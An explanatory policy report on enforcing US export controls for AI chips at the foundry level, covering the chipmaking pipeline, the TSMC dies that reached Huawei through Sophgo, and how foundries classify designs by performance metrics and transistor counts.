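# Enforcing AI chip rules at the foundry, whoever designs the chip

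## How AI chips are made and where a rule can attach

Foundry-level enforcement is a way to control advanced AI chips by placing legal duties on the factories that make them, whoever the customer is, instead of on the companies that design them. Most companies that sell AI chips don't own a factory that can make them. They design the chips and order the silicon from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Only a handful of foundries can make chips advanced enough for AI, and the largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

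Governments care about these chips because training and running the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of them. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Some lawmakers and researchers also want the chips to have built-in functions that reveal their location or stop them working without permission. Such proposals usually focus on a few well-known designers, especially Nvidia, whether or not they name them. Another designer can then order a comparable chip from the same factory. Something similar has already happened under an existing rule. TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a little-known Chinese designer, and the dies turned up in processors from Huawei, which TSMC could not lawfully supply without a US licence.

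### From design to finished chip

An accelerator is a chip built to run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind, though many accelerators are not graphics processors. Engineers at the design firm use a specialised programming language to describe what the circuit should do, and design software turns that description into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout. The firm usually licenses some ready-made blocks from other companies, such as the circuit that connects the processor to its memory.

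A chip designer needs the foundry's rulebook before it can start on the layout, because each generation of manufacturing process, or "node", has its own rules about how narrow a wire can be and how close two wires can lie. The foundry therefore has the customer's name, a contract and a choice of node long before it has a design. Its only information about what the chip is for and who will end up with it comes from the customer.

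Tape-out is the handover of the finished design to the foundry. The foundry receives a layout file, a very large set of flat shapes sorted by layer, which contains everything it needs to make the chip but very little that explains what the chip does. Its engineers can check the shapes against the manufacturing rules and adjust them to print properly without knowing what the circuit computes. An engineer who studied the file could still infer a fair amount from it. When it introduced its rule for foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave two reasons for not relying on such analysis. Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design file, and a chip's performance can be hard to assess from the file even when the foundry is allowed to analyse it.

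The foundry or a specialist supplier uses the adjusted layout to make the masks, which are plates that carry the pattern of each layer. Lithography machines project these patterns onto the silicon. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and a set costs millions of dollars. Adding a circuit later means paying for new masks for at least some layers and waiting months for new silicon, so a rule that requires particular circuitry has to take effect before the masks are made.

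The foundry then spends roughly three months processing wafers, which are silicon discs 30 centimetres across. A finished wafer carries a grid of identical pieces of patterned silicon called dies. The largest accelerator dies measure about 800 square millimetres, and around sixty fit on a wafer, before losses to defects. Throughout this time the foundry physically holds every die and knows exactly how many wafers it has made and on which node. The Bureau of Industry and Security singled out the node as something a foundry can verify immediately, without the customer's help. Before the wafers leave, the foundry or a contractor tests each die with fine probes to find the ones that work, normally using a test program that the designer wrote.

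A die must be packaged before a data centre can use it. Packaging means cutting up the wafer and mounting the good dies on a base that carries the wiring. In most data-centre accelerators, it also means placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor die. The memory comes from another manufacturer, such as SK Hynix or Samsung. Sometimes the foundry does the packaging itself, as TSMC does for many accelerators. Otherwise the wafers go to a packaging company chosen by the designer, which US rules call an OSAT (for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test").

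When a die leaves the foundry to be packaged by another company, neither company has all the information about the finished chip, because packaging partly determines what the chip will be. Two dies of moderate performance, for example, can be packaged together into a powerful accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described how a customer could exploit this. The customer orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number that should make a foundry suspicious, then hires a separate packaging company to build it into a product above the legal limit. The foundry never handles the finished product, and the packaging company has no part in making the die. BIS concluded that the two companies must communicate to verify even the number of transistors.

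Final testing comes next, usually at the packaging company or a firm nearby. Machines run each finished chip, sort the chips by speed and permanently switch off any faulty sections. In many designs, the test station also gives each chip its own identity by burning a serial number or a secret key into one-time fuses on the die. The testers are often the first people outside the design company to see the whole chip run, but they use the designer's programs, which don't have to exercise everything the hardware can do.

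After that the chip goes to a server maker, then to a cloud company or other buyer, and perhaps later to a second buyer. The foundry sees none of this. The designer keeps some control because its customers need its software, but it too can lose track of the chips. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

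### Governance circuitry

Governance circuitry is hardware on a chip that lets an outside party verify the chip's identity, location or use, or that limits its operation without a valid licence. Its basic function is attestation, in which the chip uses a secret key that never leaves it to sign a message stating which chip it is and what low-level software it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A licensing circuit periodically checks for a new signed permission and slows or stops the chip if none arrives. (This licence is a digital token, not one of the export licences described below.) Location verification adds timing to attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500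 kilometres of the server. A cheat can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the key.

No US law yet requires any of this. The closest thing to a mandate is the Chip Security Act. According to Faisal, congressional leaders had cleared the bill to join the annual defence bill by 4 December 2026, but Congress had not passed it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, so Commerce could meet the requirement without adding any circuits to the chips, at least on this wording.

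People close to the industry also disagree about whether the more technical options would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the answer and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But the company's conduct fits it fairly well. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI computing, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which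 can track processors for US government audits, as Faisal reported. The requirement applies only to some of Nvidia's customers and doesn't cover other companies' chips.

### Vendor-level and foundry-level rules

A vendor-level rule puts duties on named chip designers or sellers, while a foundry-level rule puts them on the factory for any design that meets a technical test.

Suppose a law orders Nvidia to build location verification into every data-centre accelerator it sells, and Nvidia complies. A two-year-old company that the law does not cover then sends the same foundry a layout for a similarly powerful accelerator, with the same node and similar memory but no location circuit. The foundry could process both companies' wafers on the same machines in the same week. A buyer who wants to hide where the chips are could buy from the second company, and the law would not apply to the sale.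 This is design-side substitution, the replacement of a covered chip with one from another designer that the rule does not cover. A foundry-level rule would require the factory to apply the same test to both layouts and refuse the second until its designer added the circuit.

Creating a substitute chip is harder than the example suggests. A leading-edge accelerator takes a large team, a few years and probably hundreds of millions of dollars to design, and customers have written a lot of software for Nvidia's chips that would need work to run on another. A buyer with government funding may not mind the cost much. A regulator can add the newcomer to the list once it notices, but by then the masks exist, some of the chips have shipped, and the people behind the company can set up another.

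A third option is to attach the rule to the product. The Chip Security Act covers chips of a certain kind when they go abroad and names no company. Most US export controls on chips work the same way. But someone has to classify each chip, and the designer is best placed to do it, so a product rule that puts no duty on the foundry relies on the designer's word. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that companies seeking to divert advanced chips may misstate the chips' performance in ways that a foundry would struggle to catch.

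Foundry-level rules come in a weaker and a stronger form. Under the weaker form, the foundry checks its customers and their designs, and treats a chip as controlled unless it is satisfied that the chip is not. The United States has had a rule like this since January 2025. Under the stronger form, which is still a proposal, the foundry refuses to make any advanced accelerator that lacks the required governance circuitry. Both forms are demanding because the foundry has excellent control over the silicon but knows rather little about its purpose. The designer knows exactly what the chip can do, but has a strong reason to lie if it means to evade the rule.

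### The vocabulary of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports mainly by requiring licences. Each licence permits a particular transaction, and BIS can review applications strictly or leniently. In January 2026, BIS (2026) set out terms for case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading accelerator, and of similar chips. Among other things, the exporter has to certify that making the chips will not take foundry capacity away from US customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test their performance. A licence requirement can apply to a shipment from the United States, to a shipment between two foreign countries (a "reexport") and to a change of hands inside one country (an "in-country transfer"). It reaches a factory in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls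 to goods made abroad with US technology.

Every controlled product has a classification number, which helps determine whether a shipment needs a licence. The most capable AI chips, which BIS defines mainly by a measure of computing power, are in class 3A090.a. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 presumes that a logic chip made on an advanced node belongs in this class unless someone BIS trusts, or certain technical facts, can show that it does not. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that this presumption also covers chips with other functions and leaves foundries with the largest share of the compliance work. The analysis pairs the rule with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the same month. BIS never enforced that scheme and formally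 rescinded it in November 2026, but the foundry rule remains in place in a stricter form.

The rules also depend on a chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and chip rules most often refer to D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. This group includes China, which here covers Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November 2026 changes. Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately. Groups A:1 and A:5 contain close US partners. Many provisions also depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The November rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to five countries outside these groups where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,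 Thailand and Brazil.

That rule hardly uses the term "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and that some agencies still use the old term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites the order in a footnote and uses the new terms throughout, so its "advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips. This report uses "AI" for both terms.

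Last, a licence requirement can depend on who is buying. The Entity List names companies that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence, and for some of them the requirement extends to foreign-made chips. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a notice published at the time by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explained that a foundry would need a licence before sending chips to any of them or to anyone acting on their behalf. The duty falls on the foundry, but it depends on a list of names, so it has the same weakness as a vendor-level rule. A listed company can have an unlisted one place the order, and BIS reported in 2025 that it had seen persistent attempts to evade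 the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

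## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through Sophgo

Huawei is the best-documented case of a company on the US Entity List getting advanced chips through a company that was not on it. The United States added Huawei to the list in 2019 and in 2020 cut it off from chips made with US technology anywhere in the world (Fortune, 2024). TSMC, until then one of Huawei's suppliers, stopped taking its orders and says it has shipped nothing to Huawei since September 2020. In 2024, a Canadian research firm took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a TSMC die inside.

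### Orders in another company's name

Huawei sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. TSMC made the compute die of the original Ascend 910 from 2019 until the cut-off. Huawei never held a launch event for the successor, the Ascend 910B, which was first seen in servers in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*. In August 2023 the Chinese company Iflytek unveiled a server built around the chip, and the search company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units that year. A Huawei executive said in June 2024 that the 910B was on a par with Nvidia's A100, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain*. It was natural to assume that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, made the 910B, since SMIC had produced a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei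 phone in 2023.

Sophgo is a Chinese company that designs general processors and AI chips for particular jobs, such as analysing video. According to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, it has ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines whose head reportedly co-founded Sophgo. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in an August letter to BIS that Huawei obtained the dies through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024. On his account, Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them.

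Sophgo was probably harder to catch than some descriptions of it suggest. Moolenaar calls it a front company, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), wrote of an "intermediary shell entity". A foundry that looked into a shell company would have a fair chance of noticing that it had no engineers or products, but Sophgo had both. AI chips were its business, so an order for an AI die would not have looked unusual. The order was also small for TSMC. Even the highest published estimate, about $500 million, is roughly 0.3 per cent of TSMC's revenue over those two years.

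### The teardown and what followed

The Canadian firm TechInsights dismantles electronics and studies the parts under microscopes. Each foundry's process leaves characteristic dimensions and structures in the silicon, so an analyst with a good reference library can often tell who made a die. In October 2024 TechInsights attributed the main die of an Ascend 910B to N7HPC, a variant of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, as heise reported. The packaging resembled TSMC's method for joining dies and memory, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy. If they were right, the die left TSMC unpackaged and another company assembled the accelerator.

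Public accounts don't give a complete order for that month's events. On 18 October TSMC responded to a press report that the Commerce Department was looking into its work for Huawei. BIS officials had met TSMC executives in mid-October to discuss TSMC's supply chain, though one of Bloomberg's sources said the teardown did not come up. Bloomberg then revealed the TechInsights finding. TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company, and halted shipments to that customer. Within days Reuters and The Information had identified the customer as Sophgo.

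Sophgo denied this, saying that it complied with the law and had no direct business with Huawei, according to Shilov in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Shilov also reports that Sophgo said it had sent TSMC a report of its own investigation to prove this. Sophgo has not made that report public. Huawei's denial was narrower. It said it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rules took effect, which could be literally true if another company placed the orders.

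The US government acted before publicly explaining what had happened. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). On 15 January 2025 BIS added sixteen entities, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. In its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), BIS accuses them of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's chip production but does not mention Huawei. BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule the same day, which Moolenaar describes as a response to the Sophgo case.

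For some months it remained unclear which Huawei products contained the TSMC dies. In March 2025 Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argued that TSMC had made only the compute die of the original Ascend 910, and that neither the 910B nor the newer 910C had anything to do with it. This was a reasonable doubt, because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the 2020 cut-off. But the same article gives the process for the original die as N7+, a different version of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology from the one TechInsights identified in the 910B. A die made on N7HPC is unlikely to be leftover stock of a die made on N7+. Then, in October 2025, TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the dies in those too, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported.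 (Moolenaar's letter dates both findings to October 2024, which seems to be a slip.)

### How many dies

Three published estimates put a number on the diversion:

- Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.
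- Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei.
- Eight days later, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the figures at 2.9 million dies and about $500 million of wafers. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that this was enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

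That split accounts for exactly 2.9 million dies if each 910B uses one die and each 910C uses two, as CSIS describes them. "More than 2 million" is a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with the higher figures.

Dividing $500 million by 2.9 million dies gives about $172 for each usable die, which allows a rough check on the number of dies. Whether TSMC could have made them at that price depends on the wafer price, the die area and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Neither TSMC nor Sophgo has published any of these figures, so the check relies on assumed values. Outside estimates of the price of a 7-nanometre wafer have tended to be around $10,000. At that price, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and each would have to yield 58 usable dies to reach 2.9 million.

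A standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The table applies it to a 300-millimetre wafer for three sizes of die. The smallest, 456 square millimetres, is the size Huawei gave for the compute die of the original Ascend 910. The largest is close to the maximum that lithography machines can print in one exposure, and 650 is simply a value in between.

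| Die area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield needed for 2.9 million | Yield needed for 2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 456 | 124 | 47% | 32% |
| 650 | 83 | 70% | 48% |
| 800 | 65 | 89% | 62% |

A mature process might leave about 0.1 defects per square centimetre. If the defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the defect density. For a 650-square-millimetre die this is 52 per cent, or about 43 flawless dies per wafer and 2.2 million in all. Designers can also rescue many flawed dies by switching off the damaged part, and Tom's Hardware reported that most of Huawei's accelerators ship with some of their compute elements disabled. Rescuing 15 of the 40 flawed dies on each wafer seems quite achievable and would bring the total to 2.9 million.

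The other two sizes fit less well. With the 456-square-millimetre die, the same money would have bought nearly 4 million flawless dies, well above any published estimate. With the 800-square-millimetre die, Huawei would have had to salvage about four-fifths of the flawed dies to reach 2.9 million. For the middle size, the required yield also depends on the wafer price, falling to 56 per cent at $8,000 a wafer and rising to 84 per cent at $12,000.

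So $500 million is a believable price for 2 to 3 million dies. This is weaker support than it may look, because the estimates might not be independent. Reuters had already reported both Heim's figure and a possible fine of $1 billion or more, under a formula that allows up to twice the value of the transactions. The $500 million figure could therefore have come from halving $1 billion. SemiAnalysis may have had its own supply-chain evidence, but the free part of its article doesn't show how it reached either number. Moolenaar's letter cites SemiAnalysis for the $500 million, so it adds no confirmation. The officials' figure probably has a separate origin, though CSIS doesn't name them or say how they counted.

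Each 910C uses two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025. At that rate, two million dies would make about 750,000 working 910Cs, rather than a million. CSIS also reports a finding, attributed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that a 910C delivers roughly 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model. On that basis, 750,000 910Cs would be equivalent to around 450,000 H100s for this kind of work, provided Huawei could find enough high-bandwidth memory.

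### What is established and what is alleged

There is strong physical evidence that TSMC made the dies in the Huawei accelerators that TechInsights examined. The firm reached the same conclusion about two products a year apart, and Patel and colleagues wrote that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. CSIS notes that an unnamed Taiwanese official also told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC acknowledged only that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or into that company's product, without naming the customer or the restricted company.

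A teardown can identify the factory that made a die but not who ordered it, so the link to Sophgo rests on other evidence. Reuters, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that Sophgo's chip matched the one in the 910B. Their account is consistent with TSMC's decision to suspend Sophgo and with Sophgo's later addition to the Entity List. It also explains how a current Huawei product could contain a recent TSMC die when TSMC had no dealings with Huawei. The case against Sophgo is persuasive, but the company denies it, and no court or agency has published findings that would settle the matter.

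Almost nothing is public about the route the dies took. They might have gone straight from Sophgo to Huawei, or through a packaging company or a trader. CSIS writes of "shell companies" in the plural, while the press named only Sophgo. Heise found Sophgo's involvement surprising because Bitmain depends heavily on TSMC and had a lot to lose by angering it. Sophgo's managers may not have known where the dies were going, or may have thought the money was worth the risk. Heise's argument has some force, but it does not explain how a die that Sophgo ordered came to match Huawei's.

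Huawei allegedly kept getting TSMC-made chips through intermediaries after Sophgo. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis reported a rumour, which it said it could not verify, that Huawei was still getting wafers through another company. By September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were more confident, writing in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that they believed TSMC was making Huawei's networking switches for shell companies that placed the orders. They also believed that Huawei had got a data-centre processor made on TSMC's more advanced 5-nanometre technology. No teardown comparable to those of the Ascend chips has publicly confirmed either belief.

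### The investigation of TSMC

The Commerce Department has not publicly accused TSMC of knowing that the dies were for Huawei. But according to Claims Journal, TSMC needs a US licence to make chips for Huawei, and also to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Heim argued that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, regardless of the final user. If he is right, TSMC could have broken the rules even if Sophgo had kept every die.

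The dates could complicate that argument. The country-wide control of October 2022 covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. For about a year, Nvidia legally sold China versions of its leading chips with slower connections, until the United States changed the thresholds in October 2023. Some of Sophgo's orders date from that year. Whether those shipments needed a licence would depend on the die's specifications, including the ones Sophgo gave TSMC, and neither company has published them.

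Reuters's figure of $1 billion or more is a legal ceiling for the fine rather than a forecast. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million to SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*. But Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei more than $1.1 billion of hard drives, a little over a quarter of their value. Bosch's penalty was half the value of its sales to Huawei, according to Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. For $500 million of wafers, these ratios give a fine of between about $135 million and $1 billion.

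In April 2025 Reuters could not establish when or how the case would end. It noted that the United States was renegotiating trade with Taiwan and that TSMC had just announced a further $100 billion of investment in US factories. There is no public evidence that either delayed the case, though both would be understandable reasons for delay. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had told senators at his nomination hearing that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern". Sixteen months after the Reuters report, Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty "potential" in his letter to Kessler. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a charge, a settlement or a fine. TSMC says that it is committed to complying with the law and that it has cooperated with the authorities since it notified them in October 2024.

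### Why nobody stopped the order

TSMC's defence is that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about who uses the final products and for what. It told shareholders that it therefore cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts its chips. This is a fair description of TSMC's position after the wafers leave.

That defence is weaker for the design, because TSMC had the layout. According to Shilov, Reuters reported that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had manufactured. TSMC could in principle have compared the two, but foundries keep customers' designs apart to protect trade secrets, and Sophgo's contract may have ruled out such a comparison. TSMC has not said what checks it ran on Sophgo or its design. Moolenaar said that under the system at the time, Chinese companies or their fronts could simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and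 its final user. BIS's November 2026 rule now stops foundries from assuming a design's performance from the customer's specifications, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

The discovery also came late. More than a year passed between Iflytek's server and the teardown, and TSMC was filling Sophgo's orders for at least part of that time. When TSMC stopped shipments, it could not recover the dies already in China. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that this "die bank" had sustained Huawei's accelerator production through 2024 and 2025 and would last up to nine months more. No public account suggests that a routine check by TSMC or BIS had detected the problem before TechInsights examined the chip. TechInsights could examine it because Huawei was supplying the 910B to other companies and a unit had reached a laboratory in Canada.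 If Huawei had kept the accelerators in its own data centres, outsiders would have been much less likely to obtain one.

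## How a foundry can tell that a design is an advanced accelerator

Whether a foundry needs a US licence to ship an AI die depends mainly on two numbers, total processing performance and performance density. The layout file contains neither, and the foundry has to classify the design before there is a working chip to measure. The customer knows both numbers but may lie about them.

### How US rules measure a chip

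Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate and by convention count it as two operations. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's theoretical peak rate of such operations, weighted by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction published a month after the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, gives the full definition. TPP is the total for all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Chips usually run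 about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length makes different designs roughly comparable. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised, fin-like kind that foundries use at about 16 nanometres and below. The two numbers together determine the chip's class:

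| Class | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia's A100, the leading accelerator of 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 826 square millimetres. Its TPP is therefore 4,992 and its performance density 6.04, just over both thresholds for 3A090.a. The density threshold stops designers from making efficient chips slightly weaker and selling more of them. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 falls outside 3A090.a only if it has more than about 810 square millimetres of silicon, which is close to the largest die that lithography machines can print.

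Huawei's original Ascend 910 is below the main TPP threshold but meets 3A090.a because of its performance density. Huawei gave its speed as 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,096. Its compute die measures 456 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 9. Including the package's 168-square-millimetre input-output die would lower that to 6.6, which is still enough for 3A090.a.

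The classification also depends on a chip's purpose. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both classes if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, and inspecting the silicon cannot show how somebody intends to market it.

### Why the layout doesn't settle it

To calculate TPP from a layout, an engineer would have to find the multipliers among billions of transistors, count them, work out what bit lengths they accept, and estimate how fast they run. Suppose a design has eight grids of 128 by 128 multipliers, or 131,072 multipliers, each of which starts one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. At 1.05 gigahertz, the chip performs about 138 trillion multiply-accumulates per second and has a TPP of 4,404. Raising the clock speed by about 10 per cent, to 1.15 gigahertz, increases the TPP to 4,823, which is over the main threshold. The layout could be identical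 in both cases.

The layout limits the clock speed, because signals take time to travel through the wires and gates. But the designer normally does the timing analysis, and the achievable speed also depends on voltage and cooling. After manufacture, the designer can lower the speed in software or switch off some of the multipliers, and may be able to reverse either change if it has planned for that.

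It is much easier to judge roughly whether a design is an accelerator. Large accelerators contain huge grids of identical arithmetic blocks surrounded by memory, and an experienced engineer who saw these would probably guess their purpose. Lennart Heim argues that TSMC should have recognised Sophgo's design as an AI chip, which would have required only this kind of judgement. But an engineer can recognise an accelerator without knowing which side of the 4,800 threshold it falls on, and a foundry that refuses a lawful order on a guess may lose a customer.

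The confidentiality contracts mentioned earlier may also forbid the foundry from studying the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not say how common such terms are, and a government could presumably order foundries to stop agreeing to them. But customers hand over their most valuable designs partly because they trust the foundry not to study them. BIS avoided the problem by choosing criteria that a foundry can check without understanding the circuit.

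A laboratory can measure a chip's performance directly once the chip is finished, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires such tests for sales of the H200 to China. These tests can check a known product that is about to be exported, but they come too late to help a foundry decide whether to start making an unknown one.

### What the foundry can check

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule starts with the node. It covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. Node names have become marketing labels that no longer match a particular dimension on the chip, so the Bureau of Industry and Security tied the term to a 2016 industry roadmap. The node is easy for a foundry to verify but very crude as a test for accelerators, because nearly all recent phone and computer processors meet it too. (Older-node chips escape it altogether.)

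The foundry also knows the area of each die exactly. Area says little alone, since a die made at 3 nanometres can hold several times as many transistors as one of the same size made at 16. Multiplying the two together gives what the rule calls the approximated transistor count:

count = transistor density of the node × area of the die

The density here is the maximum number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, rather than the number the designer put there. The result is therefore an upper limit, which BIS acknowledges may be well above the true count. If that limit is below the legal threshold, the foundry can clear the die without opening the layout file.

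The table shows the die area at which this calculation reaches 30 billion transistors, the rule's basic threshold. The densities are approximate third-party estimates for TSMC's processes.

| Process | Highest density (million per mm²) | Die area that reaches 30 billion (mm²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 |
| 3 nm | 200 | 150 |

At 16 nanometres, a single die can't reach the threshold because it would have to be larger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure, but a die not much larger than a phone processor reaches it at 3 nanometres.

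For borderline cases, the rule also lets the foundry use standard design-checking software to estimate the number of transistors from the layout file. This is slightly at odds with BIS's point about contracts, but counting transistors requires much less insight into the design than measuring its performance. A transistor forms where a strip on the gate layer crosses a strip of active silicon, and software can count these crossings without identifying what any of the transistors do.

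Not every crossing is a working transistor. Designers fill empty areas with "dummy" transistors so that polishing and etching affect the whole wafer evenly. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to leave dummies out of the count because they add nothing to performance. BIS's text refers to "both active and passive" transistors, which could be read as including them. Leaving them out would make the count a better guide to performance, but the software would have to analyze more of the customer's design, tracing the wiring to tell which transistors are dummies. It would also give a dishonest customer a reason to disguise working transistors as dummies.

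The remaining sign is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which large AI models use because they need data faster than ordinary memory chips can supply it. Phone processors don't use HBM. BIS's definition covers any DRAM chip, stacked or single, that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, whether or not it follows the industry standard. HBM needs a wide interface on the processor die, with thousands of closely spaced contacts, which a foundry could often recognise if it looked. But a foundry that ships bare dies can see, at most, that the designer has left room for the memory.

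### From 50 billion transistors to 30 billion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first gave foundries a transistor threshold in October 2023, in Red Flag 19. Red flags are official warning signs that oblige an exporter to ask more questions, and this one applied when a product would contain both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that saw both had to investigate the customer, the use and the destination. If it couldn't resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

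BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also belong in 3A090. The red flag didn't cover those chips, so a customer could keep its design under the threshold and the foundry could accept its word that the chip wasn't in 3A090. In January 2025 BIS introduced a presumption that advanced-node logic chips are in 3A090.a and lowered the threshold to 30 billion. A transistor count below that is one way to overcome the presumption. The other is to rely on performance figures from a designer that BIS trusts. A large chip no longer needs to contain HBM to fail this transistor test.

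The limits for a finished package depend on the year and the memory:

- Below 30 billion transistors, the package passes with or without HBM.
- Without HBM, it passes below 35 billion if the shipment takes place in 2027.
- Without HBM, it passes below 40 billion if the shipment takes place in 2029 or later.

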